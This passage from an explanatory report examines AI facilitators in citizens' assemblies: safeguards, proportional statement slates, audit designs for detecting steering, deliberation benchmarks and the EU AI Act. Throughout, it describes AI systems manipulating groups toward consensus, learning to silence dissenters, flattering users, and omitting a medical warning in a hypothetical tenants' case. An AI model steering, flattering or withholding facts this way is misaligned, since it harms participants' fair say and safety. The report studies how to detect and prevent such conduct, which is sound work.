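In a conversation published as Green and Tang (2025), Tang also says that if a system must optimise something, it should be people's "civic muscle", their ability to take part in decisions that affect them. This is a better goal than agreement, but it still needs a measure, and a council that measured it by attendance might raise attendance without strengthening that ability. The 6-Pack's contracts are more practical. Civic AI explains that the operator and the community agree beforehand what will make the system pause, and that the operator deposits money, which it loses if it breaks the terms.

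A system can disclose its objective in one sentence, such as "This system shows you the draft it expects most of you to approve." Participants would then know that it is doing more than helping them understand one another. But Enríquez and colleagues point out that a system could be fully transparent about its mechanisms and still manipulate people. In the experiment with imagined quarrels, labelling the advice as AI-written did not reduce its effect on people. The label did not disclose what the system was optimising, so a notice that states the objective might work better. Disclosure is most useful when people can act on it by asking for another objective or switching the system off.

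### During the discussion

Enríquez and colleagues recommend making AI help optional, offering several options so that none becomes an anchor, and having people check whatever the system writes. The experiment with suggested rewordings in conversations about guns shows that optional help can work. Enríquez and colleagues also describe a trial on the adhocracy+ platform, where recommending comments to users increased participation and did not reduce their sense of autonomy. As they describe the two studies, neither isolates the effect of being able to refuse help. Being able to refuse also protects people less in a group, because Ben can ignore a facilitator's summary but cannot stop Ana and Chloe from reading it.

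A facilitator that only asks questions cannot anchor the group on a proposal of its own. In an experiment by Enríquez, a language model asked people to set out the arguments for their positions and added no information. Their positions became less extreme, and they felt as much in control as people in the other conditions. The change came from considering other perspectives rather than from better arguments.

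This is encouraging, but feeling in control is weak evidence of being in control. Moving people towards the middle also changes what they think. If Ben is right about the mosquito nets, a tool that makes him more moderate makes the final split worse. Tessler and colleagues add that one-to-one coaching builds rapport, which increases the risk of manipulation.

Questions can suggest answers, too. "What would a family on a flooded roof want?" clearly leads to a particular answer without stating it. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, a 2026 paper from an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, describes a Japanese tool called Cartographer. After an expert's talk, the tool asks each assembly member what they think and what they do not yet understand, and the members review the answers together before discussion. One of its developers, Shutaro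 Aoyama, admits that the order of the questions and the language of the summaries affect the result. Aoyama calls the worst outcome "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience), in which the system composes a coherent view for someone and presents it as their own.

DemocracyNext also proposes that AI should flag when a group is nearing consensus without having dealt with a strong objection. In the charity discussion, before anyone tested for agreement, the system would point out that nobody had answered Ben's doubts about flood relief. The chatroom bot that added missing arguments shows that software can broaden a discussion in this way.

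But a devil's advocate, who argues against a proposal regardless of their own view, can also steer a group. A facilitator that always attacks the leading proposal will tend to protect the runner-up or the status quo. If it also chooses the objections, a slight bias in the model can determine which proposals face hard questions. A safer rule would be to repeat, for every proposal, only the objections that participants have raised and nobody has answered. The drawback is that the group won't hear objections that none of its members has thought of.

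### Friction and people's own skills

DemocracyNext is mainly concerned with what people can still do once the AI is gone. It lists seven skills that people practise when they deliberate: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. Following the scientist David Krakauer, it calls a tool complementary if people keep the skill when the tool is taken away, as they keep arithmetic after training with an abacus, and competitive if the skill declines.

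On this view, participants lose almost nothing when AI handles translation, captions and scheduling. They lose some practice when it writes a first-pass summary, but that may be acceptable if they then revise the summary. For example, a 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, worked in seven languages, and a facilitator reviewed the summaries that members received in their own language. DemocracyNext thinks that handing over the whole job of making sense of a discussion goes too far. Facilitators told the institute that groups lose energy when AI takes over this work.

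Sorting its own ideas into themes also gives a group some protection against steering, because its members know what they left out. There is less evidence that people lose deliberative skills when AI does this work for them. DemocracyNext cites a study in which ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading lowered people's performance once the help stopped. DemocracyNext has no such measurements for deliberation and calls for researchers to develop them.

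Friction can also deter participants. Suppose 100 residents of a town join an online discussion, 30 of them shift workers, and the organiser requires everyone to answer two opposing comments before posting. If half the shift workers and a tenth of the others give up, 15 shift workers remain among 78 participants, and their share falls from 30% to 19%. The discussion may improve, but it represents the town less well. Enríquez and colleagues sensibly argue that AI should make information easier to get but should not cut short the work of weighing it.

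A time limit, combined with a rule about turns, helped the less popular option in the first discussion at Yale. But DemocracyNext criticises Stanford's online platform for giving everyone equal speaking time, because some people need longer to make a point and a rigid limit may silence them. A facilitator could keep a time limit and allow exceptions when someone is upset or needs to explain something complicated.

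### Tracing and correcting a draft

A group statement may misrepresent participants by adding a claim nobody made or blurring one of their own. Zaghouani proposes tracing each clause of a draft to the contributions behind it. Software scores how similar the clause is to each contribution. It then removes the likely sources, rewrites the draft and checks what changes, because similarity does not prove influence. Participants could ask why a clause is there or what their own contribution influenced. The second question is the better check against steering, because tracing the words in a draft cannot reveal what the draft omits.

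In Zaghouani's worked example, 12 of 200 people discussing urban transport argue for disability access. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but not wheelchair-accessible vehicles, which were their main point. One person from this group challenges the clause and chooses among three new wordings, and the system records the change. Everyone may make three challenges per round, and people in under-represented groups get up to two more. But the whole statement is reconsidered only if about a fifth of participants ask for it. The 12 make up 6% of the assembly, so they can reword a clause but cannot block a statement that still doesn't address their concerns.

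Zaghouani has not built the system but estimates that, with 5,000 participants, the AI services would cost about $80 and facilitators would spend four hours on review. The four-hour figure depends on software resolving almost all the participants' challenges. If one participant in twenty made a challenge and a facilitator spent five minutes on each, the review would take about 21 hours. Detailed tracing may also discourage people from speaking frankly about sensitive subjects.

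Tang and Green propose a simpler safeguard, which is to give each contributor a receipt. The receipt is a link that shows how the system used their words, with a button to say "that's not what I meant".

Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people how the reward model predicts they will rank the drafts, so they can correct the system earlier. In the earlier example, this could have saved the Saturday closure from the wrong prediction. They also suggest prompting people for clarification when the system's predictions of their preferences are uncertain. Both ideas would give people another chance to exaggerate, and some might accept a wrong prediction because it looked authoritative.

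The critique round in the Habermas Machine experiments gives correction better experimental support than most safeguards have. But the experiments measured whether people preferred the corrected text, which does not establish that correction protects them from steering. AI can also help with the checking, as in a 2022 study cited by Tessler and colleagues, where critiques by AI models helped people find more flaws in summaries.

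### A slate of statements in place of one

Offering people three drafts instead of one does not help much if all three are bland. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter condition, that the slate of statements must represent people in proportion to their numbers. It combines language models with social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. A model writes new statements, and a voting procedure assembles the slate. The statements on it may contradict one another.

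Suppose n people are to receive a slate of k statements, with each person matched to one statement and each statement standing for about n/k people. Whenever a group of at least n/k people would all rate the same possible statement at or above a given level, at least one member must be matched to a statement that he or she rates at least that highly. Under this rule, a slate cannot leave a group entirely unrepresented if the group is large enough to deserve a statement and united enough to share one.

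The guarantee, which Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation, requires satisfying only one member of a group. But it also applies to the remaining members if there are still n/k of them, so the number of people who share a statement and are left with something worse must be below n/k.

To build the slate, the system looks for a statement and n/k people such that the least satisfied of them is as satisfied as possible. It adds the statement, sets those people aside and repeats the search among the rest. In an invented example, ten residents rate three statements about the high street from 0 to 6, and the slate has room for two:

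| Statement | Five residents who want the closure | Five residents who oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| "Close the high street to cars on Saturdays" | 6 | 0 |
| "Keep the high street open to cars every day" | 0 | 6 |
| "Our high street should be safe, lively and easy to reach" | 4 | 4 |

A system that picks one statement by average rating chooses the vague one, which averages 4 while the others average 3. On a slate of two, each statement represents five people. The slate includes closure because five people rate it 6, and staying open because the other five rate it 6. A slate with only the vague statement would break the guarantee, because five people who could all have had a statement they rate 6 would each get one they rate 4.

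If one opponent changes sides, six residents favour the closure. The system sets five of them aside, leaving the sixth with the four opponents, and then chooses one statement for this remaining group. "Keep open" gets 0 from the sixth supporter, so the vague statement wins with 4. The four opponents make up 40% of the residents, but a slate of two protects only groups of five or more. With five statements, each would stand for two people, so three would favour the closure and two would favour staying open. An organiser can therefore leave a large minority without its own statement by asking for a shorter slate.

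In a second paper called *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) limit the total length of the slate instead of the number of statements. In their example, nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would represent everyone, but readers might think the group was evenly divided. Under their version of the guarantee, the majority's opinion gets 90 words of a 100-word slate. The guarantee weakens only gradually when the language model makes mistakes. As errors grow, a group must be larger, or prefer another statement more strongly, before the guarantee protects it.

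Fish and colleagues tested their method in August 2024 on opinions about abortion. GPT-4o wrote five statements based on the views of 100 Americans, and 100 other Americans rated them. Three statements were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one combined discomfort with abortion and support for allowing it in cases of special hardship. The researchers matched 20 raters to each statement, and 84 of the 100 said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

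The result is good but somewhat flattering, because the researchers chose the matching that gave the highest average rating. A slate that GPT-4o wrote from a single request did nearly as well, with 78 people in the top two categories. The researchers also checked whether either slate had ignored a group of people. The largest group that a statement from the other slate would have served better had five people under the new method and nine under the single request. A group of 20 would break the guarantee, so both slates passed this limited check. The trial is decent evidence that a model can represent a range of opinions, but it did not test whether a slate reduces steering, because the participants never deliberated.

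For important decisions, Fish and colleagues advise organisers to "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as on the slate, and organisers would adopt the slate only if the votes revealed no group that it had ignored. People would then have the final say over the model's slate, although the vote could not reveal a shared view that nobody had written down. Even with a slate, the residents or the council still have to decide whether to open or close the street.

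### Dissent and the right not to agree

The Habermas Machine's final vote could easily include a third option, "neither of these speaks for us". Zaghouani proposes that randomly selected participants review the draft and suggest changes before everyone votes on it, with a minimum turnout. If the vote fails, the organiser should report that the group did not agree, rather than keep asking for new drafts until one passes.

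This would relieve some of the pressure on the last person to object, who would no longer be ruining the exercise. But it would also help people who hold out because they want nothing to change. The organiser should therefore announce beforehand what will happen if the group doesn't agree, such as an ordinary vote with the split published.

When a group adopts a statement, it can publish the dissent alongside it. Zaghouani would require every draft to name a conflict that the group has not resolved, such as "We disagree about whether a safer street is worth the lost trade." Describing a disagreement accurately can also help to resolve it. According to Civic AI, one side in Taiwan's deliberation on marriage equality was arguing about individuals' right to marry and the other about kinship between families. Once people saw this, they could support legalising the weddings without imposing the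 kinship ties, which a compromise halfway between the two sides would not have achieved.

Dissenters should write their own objections, because a system that softens a group statement can also soften a dissent. Deciding how much space to give them is harder. Space in proportion to numbers is fair for opinions, but if only one resident in a thousand knows that a bridge cannot carry lorries, that resident still needs a full sentence to say so.

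The sponsor can still ignore all of this. Civic AI calls glossy reports that lead to the same outcomes as before "listening theatre", and recommends spot checks and an outside body with a veto. It also favours a duty to adopt a recommendation or explain why not. A council could meet this duty with boilerplate, so someone outside the council needs the power to reject a poor explanation. Zaghouani considers these systems inappropriate where participants have no real influence over the outcome.

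## How steering can be detected and who should check

Participants who saw one facilitator run one discussion can rate their satisfaction, but they don't know what they would have decided with another facilitator or with none. Agreement scores don't measure this either, so an auditor has to compare groups to detect steering.

Ratings do not even track how much a system influences people. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), people discussed policy with six AI models. Participants found DeepSeek V3.1 accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities, but the models did not differ significantly in how they changed people's views. Parisi and colleagues call high satisfaction scores "often misleading" as evidence that a conversational system is safe and effective. They recommend measuring separately how far groups agree, what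 they decide, how the discussion runs and how people feel about it.

### A basic audit

Suppose a council is choosing between two AI facilitators, A and B. It recruits 300 groups of three for the charity task, and every member privately writes down an opening split. The council then randomly gives 100 groups facilitator A, 100 groups facilitator B and 100 groups no facilitator. Afterwards members privately write a final split, rate the discussion, and say whether they would accept their group's average as binding. The invented results are:

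| | No facilitator | Facilitator A | Facilitator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (0–100) | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Average split (flood, malaria, forest) | 33, 47, 20 | 34, 46, 20 | 43, 37, 20 |
| First speaker's weight | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Malaria supporters who accept the result | 74% | 75% | 58% |

Groups with B gave flood relief 10 points more than groups without a facilitator, although the first two rows show no reason to worry about B. If the standard deviation of group averages is 15 points, luck alone would make two sets of 100 groups differ by about 15 × √(2/100), or 2 points. B's gap of 10 is therefore very unlikely to be luck. A's gap was only 1 point, which luck could easily produce.

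The fourth row shows the first speaker's estimated influence on the decision. In B's groups, the first speakers started at an average of 55 for flood relief, the other two members started at 22, and the groups ended at 43. The first speaker's weight is therefore (43 − 22)/(55 − 22), or 0.64, compared with about 0.33 if all three members had an equal say. B evidently tends to call on supporters of flood relief first, and the groups then move towards them.

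For the last row, the auditor has to decide before the discussion whose acceptance to measure, for example everyone whose opening split gave malaria at least half. Asking only those who still disagree at the end would be unfair to the better facilitators, because a facilitator that pressed people into changing their figures would have few dissenters left to ask.

These results show that B changes decisions, but not that it does so wrongly. Flood supporters might have had a good argument that the other groups never heard. The auditor can test this by randomly choosing whom B calls on first in more groups. If the money goes to the first speaker's preferred charity, whichever it is, speaking order probably matters more than the argument for flood relief.

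### Why small shifts need many groups

The number of groups needed in each arm of an audit, for an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% threshold, is roughly

16 × (σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of group averages and δ is the shift. With σ at 15 points, a 10-point shift takes 36 groups per arm, a 5-point shift takes 144 and a 2-point shift takes 900. Halving the shift quadruples the number of groups. Recruiting larger groups helps much less than recruiting more of them, because people who have just agreed with one another give nearly the same answer.

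An auditor needs fewer groups if each one tries every facilitator, as in the study by Parisi and colleagues. They calculated that they needed 264 groups to detect a difference in consensus of 0.19 standard deviations, and 225 completed the study. But they chose that sample size to study consensus, not steering. Each group discussed each charity only once, so comparing what a charity received under different facilitators meant comparing different groups, and the repeated rounds did not reduce the number needed. With about 75 groups per arm and a standard deviation of 15 points, an audit would probably miss any shift much smaller than 7 points.

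Shifts in opposite directions are even harder to detect. Suppose a facilitator pushes half its groups 10 points towards flood relief and the other half 10 points away from it. The average does not move, so an auditor who compares only averages will not find the steering. The standard deviation rises from 15 to √(15² + 10²), or about 18, but detecting that increase would take more than 200 groups per arm.

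An auditor can run a cheaper check without participants by taking a transcript, swapping "flood relief" and "malaria" throughout, and seeing whether the facilitator's next remark changes in the same way. If the facilitator asks for evidence about mosquito nets but not about flood relief, it treats the two sides differently. This test can cover thousands of transcripts a day, but it cannot measure how people would respond to the remarks.

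### Comparing AI influence with deliberative polls

An auditor who finds a shift in opinion still needs a standard for judging it. Hewitt and colleagues propose using the Deliberative Poll, which James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and take the survey again. The change in average opinion suggests how the public's views would shift if people had time to consider the matter. People who disagree about a policy might still accept this process as a fair way to change minds.

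*DeliberationBench* uses 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, each with 393 to 962 participants. Half the topics concerned how AI chatbots should behave, and the rest covered taxes, benefits, energy and elections. One proposal was for the government to give every adult $1,000 a month.

The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans online. Each rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to one of six models popular in 2025, and rated the proposals again. The models were DeepSeek V3.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Scout, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers randomly assigned three-quarters of participants to discuss their topic and the rest, the control group, to discuss travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said they had changed their views.

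For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after the AI conversations with the average change in the earlier poll. The two were positively associated for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01). They found no association in the control group (p = 0.46 and 0.26), which suggests that discussing the topic was responsible. But the control group was only a third as large as the other group, so a similar association would have been harder to detect there.

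The standard deviation of opinion fell by 0.13 points in the polls, but rose by 0.11 after the AI conversations on political proposals and by 0.10 after those on chatbots. The rise was statistically significant, but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07), so it is uncertain whether the conversations caused it. The polls also narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, while the AI conversations barely changed it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason, though they did not test it. Another may be that nobody in the AI conversations met an opponent.

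Different influences can therefore produce the same change in the average. Suppose two people rate a proposal 4 and 6. If the first person moves to 6, the average rises by one point and the disagreement disappears. If they move to 3 and 9 instead, the average rises by the same amount but the disagreement triples. A facilitator that seeks agreement is likely to err by narrowing opinion more than a poll would, so an auditor should compare the spread as well as the average.

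Hewitt and colleagues do not want developers to use the benchmark as a training target. A model could produce the same changes as a poll through a very different process, and some of its influence might be better than a poll's. Goodhart's law is another reason not to train on the benchmark. If a developer rewarded a model for raising support for a proposal by 0.8 points, the model would learn whatever methods achieved that, including flattery and selective use of facts, and the benchmark would give it a high score.

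### Whether the polls are a fair standard

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their standard. Experts must choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is completely neutral. The method comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed within a few years. A model that gives people newer evidence might justifiably move them away from the poll's result.

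Opinion change is also a flawed measure. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Deliberation Happens* that opinions can change for reasons unrelated to good deliberation, as when like-minded people drive one another to extremes. Deliberative Polls have moderators too, and Spada and Vreeland wondered whether moderators who want everyone to enjoy the day hold groups back from strong conclusions. If they do, an auditor who uses the polls as a baseline for detecting steering will treat some human steering as normal.

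The polls still have advantages over most alternatives. Their organisers do not ask for consensus, participants hear competing experts, and the Tanzanian study found no sign that facilitators had contaminated its results. The benchmark is best used as an alarm. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one by one, and think a difference that benefits the company behind the model would be especially worrying. But they studied private conversations, so an auditor would need a new experiment to apply the method to facilitators.

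### Measuring the quality of the discussion

Two indices measure deliberation without relying on changes in average opinion. The Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen and colleagues introduced in 2003, scores what people say. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) uses a version with seven dimensions, including how well people justify their positions and how respectfully they treat counterarguments. An AI model scored the messages, and the researchers checked a random sample of 108 by hand.

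One of the seven dimensions gives points for efforts to build consensus, so a facilitator could raise the score by getting people to say "I think we can all live with half". An auditor should report that dimension separately. The index also has no agreed threshold for good or bad deliberation, as Bächtiger and Lindell note, so it is more useful for comparing arms than for passing or failing a facilitator. Niemeyer and colleagues object that it does not measure whether people weigh all the relevant considerations. For example, Ben, Ana and Chloe could politely justify their views for five minutes without anyone mentioning mosquito nets.

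The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures what Niemeyer and Dryzek call inter-subjective rationality. Participants privately rate 20 to 40 statements about an issue and rank a few options, before and after deliberating. The index reaches its maximum of 1 when, for every pair of participants, the correlation between their ratings equals the correlation between their rankings. It rose in 16 of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied. In one of them, 12 Australians discussed a road through the Daintree rainforest, and the index rose from −0.07 to 0.49.

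The DRI can help detect steering because pressure to agree should lower it. Suppose two people's agreement is r = 0.3 on reasons and q = 0.2 on rankings, a gap of 0.1. A facilitator then pressures them into ranking the options identically without changing their reasons. This raises q to 1 and the gap to 0.7, so the DRI falls while an agreement score reaches its maximum.

Steering is harder to detect when it works by selecting facts. If a facilitator repeats only the points in favour of flood relief, people may come to share both the reasons and the ranking, with r = 0.9 and q = 1. The gap is back to 0.1 and the DRI looks excellent. Niemeyer and colleagues accept that people could raise the index by unconsciously adopting an expert's view of an issue, but think this unlikely when advocates for different sides address the forum. A group that gets all its summaries from one AI system may lack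 that protection.

The index can also be high when people answer at random. Veri (2026), in *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, simulated such answers and found average scores of 0.39 for 30 people and 0.68 for 100. This happens because the standard formula scores two correlations as consistent when they are close to each other, even if both are close to zero. Veri's correction gives such cases less weight, which lowers the averages to 0.13 and −0.09. In five real forums, it lowered scores by at most 0.09.

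Veri's simulations correlate answers across respondents, while Niemeyer and colleagues correlate the answers of pairs of people. Group size would not inflate the pairwise version in the same way, because two people's correlation does not depend on how many others took part. Auditors should therefore report which version they used and what score random answers would get.

### Whether the losers accept the result

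A decision binds the people who argued against it, so their acceptance is worth measuring separately. An overall average can hide their low ratings. If 80% of participants got what they wanted and rate the process 4.8, and the other 20% rate it 2.8, the average is still 4.4.

According to Enríquez and colleagues, people are more willing to accept an unfavourable outcome when they believe the process was fair and inclusive. Acceptance is a flawed measure of fairness, though, because a warm facilitator can create that belief even when the process is unfair. An auditor could test for this by telling a random half of the losing side how the facilitator chose its remarks and what other groups decided, then asking everyone on that side whether they accept the result. If 74% accept it without this information and 40% accept it with the information, much of the acceptance depended on people not knowing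 these facts.

The auditor should also ask again some months later, when the decision has begun to burden people. Even lasting acceptance does not prove fairness, since people also accept decisions because they have given up. Their acceptance is more informative if the auditor also asks them another question, such as whether the group considered their best argument.

### Who should check

Participants are badly placed to detect steering. They see only one discussion, and watching for manipulation would be a second job on top of deciding how to spend public money. They can still report that a summary misrepresents them, and they are entitled to know what the system maximises and what earlier audits found.

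The sponsor has the main responsibility, because it chooses the objective and uses the result. A council that buys a facilitator to increase agreement cannot blame the vendor when the facilitator does so. But few councils could run a proper audit for a single assembly. At the $15 an hour that Parisi and colleagues paid, 225 groups of three taking part for 53 minutes each would cost about $9,000, before staff time. A vendor with hundreds of customers could easily afford that, but it is a lot for a council to spend on one evening's meeting.

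Vendors should therefore run the large comparisons and give sponsors the results. They should repeat the comparisons whenever they change the model or its instructions, because a change can quickly make earlier tests irrelevant, as OpenAI's sycophantic update showed. But vendors have a commercial interest in finding no steering, and both they and their customers like high satisfaction scores, so an independent auditor should choose the topics and measures before seeing any results. The auditor should have access to the transcripts and the selection rule, and be free to publish without the vendor's or sponsor's approval. Sponsors can write these conditions into their contracts.

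### Whether EU law bans a facilitator that steers

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative AI systems. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's network regulator. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* appeared two days later. They are not binding, but they explain how the Commission reads the article. Four conditions have to hold together:

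1. Someone sells, supplies or uses the AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

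A council that uses an AI facilitator in a real assembly meets the first condition. Systems that exist only for scientific research are exempt, but trials under real-world conditions generally are not.

The second condition is arguable. Under the Commission's guidelines, a system can be "purposefully" manipulative even if its provider did not intend it, for example when the system learns manipulative techniques because they earn better human feedback. The guidelines exclude behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided that the provider has taken suitable precautions. This is close to Klenk's distinction between accidental influence and influence that the system's goal explains. A facilitator that had learned to post "it sounds as though we're close" because dissenters then go quiet would be a plausible case of purposeful manipulation, but one that picked its remarks by predicted agreement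 and mostly asked good questions would not.

The third condition requires a substantial effect on an average member of the group. The guidelines borrow from EU consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions, so a slanted summary could count as misleading. Lawful persuasion explains the system's objectives, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to judge it. A shift of a few points in a charity budget is probably too small to count as substantial, even if an audit can detect it.

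Most agreement-seeking facilitators would fall outside the ban because of its fourth condition, significant harm. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and consider how severe, widespread and reversible it is. They mention harm to society as something that may compound these. Losing a fair say in a decision is not on the list, although it may be the most serious harm in a citizens' assembly. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are so high. EU consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, but it applies only to commercial practices, so it would not cover a citizens' assembly.

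The ban could still apply to a facilitator in a more serious case. Suppose a council's tenants are setting priorities for repairs, and the system has learned that they agree sooner when its summaries leave out medical warnings. It omits a doctor's warning about mould, the tenants vote to postpone the work, and a child with asthma ends up in hospital. All four conditions may hold, and the vendor could face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The council might not face one, since each member state decides how far authorities may fine public bodies.

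An authority would have to show that the tenants would probably have decided differently if they had read the warning. A randomised audit can provide evidence of this by giving some groups the full summary and others the edited one. Under the guidelines, it also matters whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and tried to prevent it. A vendor that had seen such audit results and sold the system unchanged would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.
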